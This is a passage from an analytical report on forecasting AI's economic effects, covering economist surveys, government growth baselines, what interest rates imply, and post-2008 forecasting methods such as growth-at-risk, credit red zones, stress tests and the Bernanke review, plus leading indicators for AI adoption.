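| Disagreement among economists about AI progress | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the economic effects is about 50 times as large as disagreement about AI itself. Cunningham, comparing published forecasts, had concluded the opposite.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Economists' growth forecasts for the three scenarios differ by little more than a percentage point, so their views on which scenario is likely can't affect their overall forecasts much. Cunningham's comparison includes forecasts based on very different views of what AI will become, and the survey may have reached few people with the most extreme of those views. The survey would also count two economists as disagreeing about economics if they imagined different AI systems when they read the rapid scenario. The institute thinks this had a limited effect, because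 the written explanations showed fairly consistent readings.

The survey has other weaknesses. The institute left out between 11 and 21 percent of economists' answers, depending on the question, because their ranges and probabilities were inconsistent with each other. The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts toward the past. The answers are at least nine months old, a long time in AI. A separate panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

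### What governments plan on

Official baselines include an even smaller effect from AI. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for the US Congress, projects economic growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, that includes an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year from AI. CBO's short-term forecast (2026) lists AI among the forces that support growth, but lower immigration and other factors offset them.

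The *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October by Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), assumes that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. The government uses the OBR's forecasts to test whether it is meeting its budget rules. In November 2025 the OBR had estimated that AI could add as much as 0.8 points within ten years, mostly in the last five, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). The OBR's forecast covers only five years, so it would miss most of that gain.

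Of the nine official and private forecasts of US growth that the Forecasting Research Institute compared, only the White House budget office's, at 2.8 percent, was higher than the economists' 2.5 percent. Federal Reserve officials and the IMF both forecast about 2 percent in the 2025 editions that the institute used. The Fed publishes the median of its officials' individual forecasts, so outsiders can't inspect a common assumption about AI. The IMF has published separate AI scenarios.

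These baselines would leave out an unlikely boom even if the forecasters took it seriously. The OBR describes its central forecast as the middle of a wide range, with higher and lower outcomes about equally likely, which makes it a median. Suppose there is an 86 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 14 percent chance of 20 percent growth. The weighted average is about 4.5 percent, but the median is 2 percent, and it would still be 2 percent if the chance of a boom rose to 49 percent. A median is a sensible choice for a budget, but it doesn't reflect how extreme the unlikely outcomes are.

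The CBO and the OBR both publish alternative projections, though fairly mild ones. In 2025 the CBO produced eight long-term alternatives. *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (The Irish Times, 2025) reports that if productivity grew 0.5 percentage points a year faster than in the CBO's baseline, US government debt would be 113 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of 156 percent. The OBR calculated that productivity growth 0.5 points higher would cut annual borrowing by about £50 billion by 2030–31, while growth 0.5 points lower would raise it by about £40 billion.

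Half a point is at the low end of what economists consider possible. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds about 0.3 points a year to GDP growth up to 2030 in the modest case, 1.6 in the substantial case and almost 6 in the extreme one. In a poll for the Kent Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, Blanchard thought it more likely than not that AI would raise productivity growth by at least half a point. The CBO and the OBR treat the outcome he considers more likely as an alternative to their baselines.

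Doug Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, would also assume a bigger boost than 0.1 points, but he told Columbia Gorge News that "I don't think anybody can know" the real number. Many economists were also uncertain when the Kent Clark Center asked its American panel whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person over the next ten years. Weighted by each economist's confidence, 46 percent agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed.

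### Reasons to keep the weight low

The strongest argument for low weights is the steady US growth that Jones traced back 150 years. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen on the next trial, when it has not happened in n trials, as 1/(n + 2). If each of the past 15 decades counts as a trial, the chance that growth breaks away from its trend in the next decade is 1/17, or about 6 percent.

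That figure is a rough guide, because the rule treats all decades alike, and the forecasters who expect a break think AI makes this one different. The count also starts in the 1870s, so it leaves out the Industrial Revolution, when growth did speed up permanently. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who proposes a much higher number.

Adoption is also slow, as the economists in the survey expected. In September 2026 only 30 percent of British businesses used any kind of AI, according to the OBR, although that was twice the share of two years earlier. Growth in output per worker has recently picked up in industries that use a lot of AI, such as information technology, but also in hotels, restaurants and shops, so the OBR doesn't treat the acceleration as clear evidence of an AI effect.

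Past alarms about automation have also looked overdone. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. US unemployment, then above 7 percent, was 4.5 percent by the end of 2025. In 2016 OECD researchers put the share at 9 percent by rating the tasks within each job instead of treating all jobs in an occupation as the same.

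The 47 percent estimate did not fail as clearly as people often suggest. Frey and Osborne estimated what machines would be technically able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs, and the second decade of their time frame runs to 2033. Some readers took the number as a forecast of unemployment, the kind of mistake the survey was meant to prevent by separating what AI can do from how firms use it. The episode is a good reason to doubt forecasts that go straight from exposed tasks to lost jobs, but it provides little evidence about how capable AI will become.

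### Forecasters missed the last productivity boom

The record of productivity forecasts also gives reason to doubt the official numbers. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* compares three decades of ten-year forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a panel run by the Philadelphia Fed, with what happened.

| Date of forecast | Forecast productivity growth over ten years | Actual growth |
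|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 1.5% a year | 2.1% to 2.7% a year |
| 2004 | 2.5% a year | 1.3% a year |
| 2023 | 1.3% a year | Not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% a year | Not yet known |

The forecasters kept their forecast at 1.5 percent while computers and the internet were spreading, raised it after the boom was well under way, and were most optimistic just as the boom ended. They lowered it to 1.3 percent in February 2023, in the first survey after the release of ChatGPT, and didn't start to raise it until a year later.

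Bad data caused much of the miss in the 1990s. In February 1997, official figures showed that productivity had grown only 0.7 percent a year over the previous decade, so the forecasters' 1.5 percent was optimistic by the published statistics. The first estimate for 1996 was 0.8 percent, and years of revisions raised it to 2.7 percent. The CBO had the same problem, and with better data it more than doubled its ten-year projection, from 1.15 percent in 1997 to 2.7 percent in 2001.

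Productivity statistics are still uncertain enough to hide an AI effect. In September 2026 Britain's statisticians changed how they estimate hours worked, which raised their estimate of productivity growth between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4 percent a year to 1.0 percent. That revision is three times the boost the OBR expects from AI. Growth in output per worker, which matters more for tax revenue, hardly changed.

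Forecasters erred in both directions, so their record is a better reason to widen the range of forecasts than to raise it. Their errors were also about a percentage point a year. The 1990s boom was a moderate change, so the fact that forecasters missed it is weak evidence that they are missing a tenfold rise in growth today. The boom does show that official data could look ordinary for several years after growth had begun to speed up.

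### What do interest rates imply?

Investors have money at stake, so market prices might reveal expectations that surveys miss. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should be high if investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. Chow and colleagues also found that countries where forecasters expect faster growth tend to have higher real rates. They took the low rates of the time as evidence that investors did not expect either outcome soon.

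The standard formula shows how much this evidence can rule out. For a bond that pays out after T years, with a probability p that growth is g₁ instead of the usual g₀, the real interest rate is

$$r = \rho - \frac{1}{T}\ln\left[(1-p)\,e^{-\gamma g_0 T} + p\,e^{-\gamma g_1 T}\right]$$

where ρ is people's impatience and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. The table sets ρ to zero and γ to 1 for simplicity, with usual growth of 2 percent and a ten-year bond.

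| What investors expect | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth for certain | 2.0% |
| 14% chance of 3.3% growth | 2.2% |
| 14% chance of 20% growth | 3.2% |
| 50% chance of 20% growth | 7.4% |
| 20% growth for certain | 20% |

The second row roughly matches what economists in the survey expect, and its effect on interest rates would be too small to detect. Even a 14 percent chance of extremely fast growth adds only about 1.2 points, because the bond's price depends mostly on the more likely case, where growth stays normal and the payment is still valuable. For a 30-year bond, the same chance adds half a point.

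Ordinary events move rates by similar amounts. Britain's ten-year government bond yields ranged from about 4.5 to 5.5 percent between March and October 2026, during war in the Middle East and rising energy prices. The real rate implied by the Survey of Professional Forecasters rose from about 1.0 percent in 2023 to 1.7 percent in early 2026. Under the formula, that rise would imply about an 8 percent chance that growth reaches 20 percent, but only if AI alone caused the rise.

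Real rates near 2 percent are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth within ten years is likely, but they are little help in judging whether its chance is 1 percent or 10 percent, which is the range in question.

Interest rates could also stay low despite fast growth if workers who fear for their jobs save more, or if most of the gains go to rich owners of capital who save much of their income. Professional forecasters haven't linked growth and interest rates consistently either. Kishor found that before 2010, they usually expected lower real rates when they expected higher productivity growth, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

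Another reason for caution is that investors also had money at stake before 2008, and market prices were most reassuring shortly before the crisis. In June 2007, US companies with poor credit ratings paid only about 2½ percentage points more than the government to borrow, close to the lowest premium on record. By December 2008, the premium was about 20 points.

### The July 2026 statement

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a statement called "We Must Act Now". They warn that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time (Lichtenberg 2026, *We are driving in the fog*). They ask economists, governments and technology companies to study the consequences and start building institutions that can handle them.

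The signers disagree about much else. They include Acemoglu, whose forecast is among the lowest, and Korinek, who has co-written some of the highest. Bernanke, Krugman and Stiglitz, who drew very different lessons from 2008, also signed, according to The Decoder. So did the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose employers benefit when people believe AI will be powerful. Tom Cunningham, one of the organizers, said "we are driving in the fog" in the announcement for the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

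The statement uses "may" and "could" and gives no probabilities, so an economist who puts the chance of such a transformation at 5 percent could sign it without changing a forecast. It is therefore weak evidence that economists now consider extreme outcomes likely, and better evidence that many of them think an unlikely outcome deserves preparation. Rudebusch's decision tree, which Fed officials saw in June 2005, also included a severe outcome without a probability or an estimate of the damage. Economists have now published rough estimates of both for AI, but the baselines that governments use to plan their budgets include neither.

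## Which changes in forecasting made after 2008 worked, and which suit AI?

Central banks and regulators changed how they forecast after 2008. Some of the new methods rely on data from past crises, so they are hard to apply to an event that has never happened. With others, the forecaster only has to assume an event and work out its consequences, which is already possible for AI.

### Putting finance into the models

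Economists soon added banks to the standard model, which had lacked them. In 2011 Mark Gertler and Peter Karadi published a DSGE model in which depositors worry that a bank's managers will divert its money, so they lend the bank only a limited multiple of its net worth. Suppose a bank has $25 of net worth and $100 of assets, and can hold assets of at most four times its net worth. If the assets lose 5 percent of their value, its net worth falls to $20 and it can hold only $80 of assets. It has to cut its remaining $95 of assets by $15, so a $5 loss shrinks the bank by $20.

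The best record of a repaired model in regular use comes from the New York Fed, whose economists added the financial accelerator and data on credit spreads to their DSGE model in 2010. The model still had no banks that could fail. *DSGE Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (Cai, Del Negro and colleagues, 2018) checks the forecasts that the staff made in real time between March 2011 and March 2016, which hindsight could not improve.

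In early 2011 Fed officials expected a fairly quick recovery, with growth above 4 percent, while the model forecast a very slow one. Growth averaged about 2 percent a year from 2011 to 2013. Over the five years, the model's growth forecasts were about as accurate as the Blue Chip consensus and much more accurate than the median Fed official's, especially two or more years ahead. The officials' inflation forecasts were more accurate than the model's up to two years ahead.

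Cai and colleagues traced the success to the financial frictions by running the model without them. In that version, the recession came mostly from short-lived shocks, so the model predicted a rebound. When the rebound didn't come, the model treated the shortfall as a new temporary shock and predicted another rebound. In the version with frictions, a jump in the risk premium lowers growth for almost three years.

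The model with frictions doesn't always predict a slow recovery. Given the data available in April 1982, it correctly forecasts a very fast one, because it attributes that recession to causes such as tight monetary policy.

Between 2011 and 2016, however, the average of past growth would have predicted output as accurately as the model did. That average would have failed badly in 1983, when US output grew by almost 8 percent. The model's advantage is therefore that it can tell a recession that ends quickly from one that doesn't, but the evidence for this comes from only two recessions. Cai and colleagues see forecasting mainly as a test of whether something is wrong with a model, and they would use the model to analyze policy.

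Forecasters could make the same change when modeling an AI bust, which Furman simulated without any losses for lenders. They could add a jump in credit spreads to the New York Fed's model, but it treats all firms alike, so it would leave out the special-purpose vehicles that hold much of the AI debt. Feedback from AI to research is much harder to add, because there are no past data from which to estimate its strength.

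### Forecasting the worst outcomes instead of the average

Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone (2019), in *Vulnerable Growth*, proposed forecasting the bad end of the range directly. Their method, called growth-at-risk, estimates a separate equation for each percentile of future growth:

$$Q_\tau(\text{growth over the next year}) = \alpha_\tau + \beta_\tau\,(\text{growth now}) + \gamma_\tau\,F$$

F is an index of financial conditions that rises when credit is hard to get, and τ is the percentile. To find the line that 5 percent of outcomes fall below, the regression gives an outcome below the line 19 times the weight of one equally far above it.

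The effect of tight credit, γ, is large and negative for the worst outcomes and close to zero for the best ones. In a made-up example, tighter credit lowers the median growth forecast from 2.7 to 1.5 percent and the fifth percentile from -0.5 to -4.5 percent, while the top of the range stays at 5.5 percent. A central bank that published only the median would report a mild slowdown and omit the much lower fifth percentile. According to *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), a Liberty Street Economics post by the same three economists, the method would have produced well-calibrated forecasts over the previous two decades. The IMF and many national institutions adopted the method.

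In *When Is Growth at Risk?*, Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on 13 advanced economies. They could estimate the average forecast reasonably well but not the shape of the range around it, and financial data added little to surveys and output data. They concluded that markets price the risk of a recession "only once they see it". When the pandemic arrived in 2020, financial data did signal the direction of the change earlier, but no model came close to predicting its size.

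*Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk* (Brownlees and Souza, 2021) compared the method with standard volatility models in 24 countries. The volatility models, which use only past growth and assume that one turbulent quarter tends to follow another, were at least as accurate.

Economists have kept improving growth-at-risk. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) presents a version whose ranges contained actual growth about as often as they should, and *Reading the Room with AI* (2026), a study of Fed officials' deliberations, still uses growth-at-risk as its benchmark. But that study has only a few hundred quarters of data. The worst 5 percent of 200 quarters is ten quarters, and several of those belong to the same recession.

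The method has a more basic flaw when applied to AI. The top of its forecast range hardly moves because US growth has never taken off, so it would assign almost no probability to 15 percent growth, whatever AI could do. It may still be useful for an AI bust, which would show up in credit conditions, but probably only after the bust had begun.

### Warnings from credit and asset prices

Before a financial crisis, debts and asset prices usually rise quickly together. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) turned this pattern into a warning sign in *Predictable Financial Crises*, using data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. A country is in the business "red zone" if, over three years, growth in business debt as a share of GDP is in the top fifth of the historical record and growth in share prices is in the top third. The household red zone applies the same cutoffs to household debt and house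 prices.

The chance of a crisis within three years is about 7 percent in normal times, 45 percent in the business red zone and 37 percent in the household red zone. The table shows how often the signals were right, including those from a "yellow zone" with lower cutoffs.

| Signal | Warnings followed by a crisis within three years | Crises with a warning in the three years before | Non-crisis years with a warning in the three years before |
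|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| Household red zone | 37% | 48% | 16% |
| Either red zone | 36% | 64% | 21% |
| Both red zones at once | 79% | 16% | 3% |
| Either yellow zone | 20% | 82% | 59% |

A warning from either red zone is wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. But Greenwood and colleagues found that growth was close to normal after false alarms, while output was 5 to 7 percent lower than usual three years after a warning that came before a crisis. They conclude that governments should ignore the warnings only if they think acting on a false alarm is extremely costly.

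The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Greenwood and colleagues' estimate of the chance of a US crisis, which also accounts for how many other countries were overheating, rose from 31 percent in 2002 to 51 percent in 2006. Their estimates use data from after the crisis, but the results are similar when they end the sample before 2008 or set the cutoffs using only earlier years.

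This doesn't necessarily contradict Plagborg-Møller and colleagues, who call recessions fundamentally unforecastable, because the studies cover different questions. A growth forecast has to get the next few quarters right, while the red zone only means that a crisis is more likely at some point in the next three years. An official deciding whether banks need more capital can use that information even without knowing when the crisis would come.

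The method could help with an AI bust. A country enters the business red zone when its business debt rises by about 9 percent of GDP in three years and share prices rise by about 30 percent after inflation. For the United States, that increase in debt would be more than $3 trillion. TS Lombard estimates that the AI industry has $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion in hidden obligations, which would not be enough on their own. Some of that debt may not appear in the statistics on business borrowing, so a country could be closer to the red zone than its data show.

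A displacement slump would probably give no such warning, because it starts with lost jobs and debt doesn't need to grow quickly beforehand.

### Stress tests

Regulators also began to estimate what a severe recession would do to banks, without estimating how likely one was. In early 2009 the Fed and other US regulators tested the 19 largest bank companies against a recession in which unemployment averaged 10.3 percent in 2010. They estimated losses of about $600 billion and told ten companies to raise a combined $75 billion in capital. Actual unemployment averaged 9.6 percent that year, so the assumed recession was severe but plausible.

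A stress test protects only against the event its designers choose. The Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that short-term interest rates would stay close to zero. Rates instead rose steeply, and the resulting losses on long-term bonds brought down Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, although the bank was not yet subject to the test.

For AI, the most useful stress test may be of public finances, because most governments tax wages more heavily than income from capital. The CBO's and OBR's official alternatives change productivity growth by half a point, which doesn't test the effect of income shifting from wages to capital. The table shows this effect for the 100-dollar economy, using made-up tax rates of 25 percent on wages and 15 percent on capital income. Its extreme case uses the 2030 results of Korinek and colleagues.

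| | Output | Wages | Tax revenue | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100 | $60 | $21.0 | 21% |
| Extreme scenario | $132 | $60 | $25.8 | 20% |
| Extreme scenario, but the extra capital income escapes tax | $132 | $60 | $21.0 | 16% |
| Labor share falls as far, but output doesn't grow | $100 | $45 | $19.5 | 20% |

If the government manages to tax the owners of AI, its revenue grows even though wages stand still. If the profits go abroad or stay untaxed inside companies, revenue doesn't grow, while about 12 percent of the workforce is unemployed and needs support. A finance ministry can learn from this that its main risk is failing to tax capital income, without deciding whether the extreme scenario has a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance.

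### The next surprise was inflation

These changes prepared forecasters for another financial crisis, but their next large error was in forecasting inflation. UK inflation reached about 11 percent in late 2022, and the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke to review its forecasting. The table gives the typical size of errors in year-ahead inflation forecasts, in percentage points, from his 2024 review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*.

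| Forecaster | 2015–2019 | April 2021–September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| European Central Bank | 0.7 | 5.0 |
| Sweden | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| New Zealand | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Norway | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Canada | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Private forecasters, for the UK | 0.6 | 4.7 |

Part of this was bad luck. The price of natural gas in Britain rose by 520 percent between early 2021 and August 2022, partly because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Bernanke thought unusually large forecasting errors were probably inevitable.

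The Bank's main model made things worse. COMPASS, a DSGE model, has no detailed energy sector, and it rules out a lasting change in expectations by assuming that people always expect inflation to return to 2 percent in the long run. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that the Bank relied too much on expectations staying steady. Bernanke found that COMPASS tends to predict too quick a return to normal. The same tendency made the model without frictions forecast a recovery year after year.

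COMPASS still had no detailed financial sector in 2024 either. The staff covered credit with a separate model, and by then they used COMPASS mainly to combine other models' results with their own judgments.

Bernanke recommended that a new framework include detailed models of finance, housing and energy, and allow expectations to drift. These are sensible additions, but most of them address past failures. A central bank that took the same approach in 2010 would have added finance to its model and been no better prepared for an energy shock.

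Bernanke's advice on procedure should stay useful for longer because it doesn't depend on guessing the next shock. He recommended that the Bank of England's staff regularly explain their large errors and treat a run of misses in one direction as a sign that the model is wrong. He also wanted them to stop making each forecast by slightly adjusting the last one, since this hides changes in the economy. He advised the Bank to publish alternative scenarios and drop its fan charts, which base their ranges mostly on past errors. Hendry and Muellbauer (2024), in *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, welcomed the review but thought its diplomatic language revealed "deep-seated failings", and they identified others.

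One of the Bank's errors is a warning for readers of AI forecasts. The Bank's rules required it to use announced policy, so its February 2021 unemployment forecast assumed that the government's scheme to pay furloughed workers would end on schedule. Most people expected the government to extend the scheme, which it soon did, and unemployment was lower than forecast.

This was a conditional forecast, which describes what would happen under an assumption that the forecaster may not believe. Acemoglu's limit on AI's productivity effect is also conditional, because it assumes that AI will hardly improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey did better by separating AI progress from its economic effects, so a reader who disagrees about AI progress can still use the economic forecasts.

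Scenarios without probabilities, like those of Korinek and colleagues, are useful for planning but easy to misread. Readers given three scenarios may treat the middle one as the forecast, even though nobody has said it is the most likely.

### Why past accuracy can't rank the AI models

A prediction pool weights each model by how well it has forecast so far. That worked for the New York Fed because its data included a financial crisis. But no country has yet experienced what the extreme AI models describe, so no data so far could have raised those models' weights.

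A small calculation shows how long a forecaster would have to wait. Suppose two models each give a bell-curve forecast of annual growth with a typical error σ of 1.5 percentage points, and their central forecasts differ by d. If one of the models is right, its log score grows faster than the other's by an average of

$$\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

a year. A lead of 2.3 points shifts the odds between the models by a factor of ten.

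| Growth in 2030 | Difference from no AI (2.0%) | Lead gained per year | Time to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario, 2.4% | 0.4 points | 0.04 | about 65 years |
| Substantial scenario, 5.4% | 3.4 points | 2.6 | about one year |
| Extreme scenario, 15.4% | 13.4 points | 40 | less than a month of such growth, if the data were that quick |

Growth data can't distinguish the modest scenario from no AI within a working lifetime. They would identify the other scenarios almost at once, but only after growth had taken off, when the change would be obvious without a model. Identifying any of the scenarios would take longer with more realistic ranges, because a bell curve understates the chance of surprises.

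Forecasters could still give every model the same weight, which worked almost as well in the New York Fed's test, but the result would depend on which models happen to exist. Two of the eight AI forecasts compared earlier in this report predict growth of 18 percent or more, so equal weights would put the chance of such growth at 25 percent, far above what most economists surveyed would accept.

### Signs that could tell the scenarios apart

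A better test is to check the models' inputs, which change sooner than GDP does. In the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all workers' tasks in mid-2026. Multiplying each scenario's assumptions for 2030 gives the share it requires that year.

| Scenario | Share of tasks done with AI at the start of 2030 | Steady growth needed each year | Share at the end of 2027 on that path |
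|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 35% | 2.2% |
| Substantial | 12% | 85% | 3.5% |
| Extreme | 30% | 140% | 5.2% |

By the end of 2027 the paths differ by a factor of more than two, while their effects on GDP would still be hard to see. A low share in 2027 would not rule out the faster scenarios, though, because new technologies often spread slowly at first and then quickly. A government would also want a survey that covers every company's AI.

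US agencies already collect data on most of the signs of fast growth that AI Frontiers proposed tracking, including wages by occupation and AI use by industry. For research, it suggests tracking patents per dollar spent and the success rate of clinical trials. In May 2026 it found that none of these signs yet pointed to fast growth. Adoption was below 10 percent in most industries, wage gaps between occupations were not narrowing, and scientific productivity had not begun to rise.

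The adoption figure is already out of date, since a quarter of US businesses used AI by December, according to Census Bureau data reported by Fortune. The research signs appear late, because a patent can follow the discovery by years and a drug trial takes even longer. If AI began to speed up science in 2027, the clinical data might not show it before the early 2030s. Wages respond sooner but are harder to interpret, since pay gaps between occupations can narrow for reasons other than AI, such as retraining or a shortage of low-paid workers.

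These signs would be more useful if institutions decided in advance how to respond to them. A finance ministry could announce that if people do more than 3.5 percent of tasks with AI by the end of 2027, it will plan its next budget on the substantial scenario. That would guard against the habit, which Bernanke criticized, of adjusting the last forecast a little each time.
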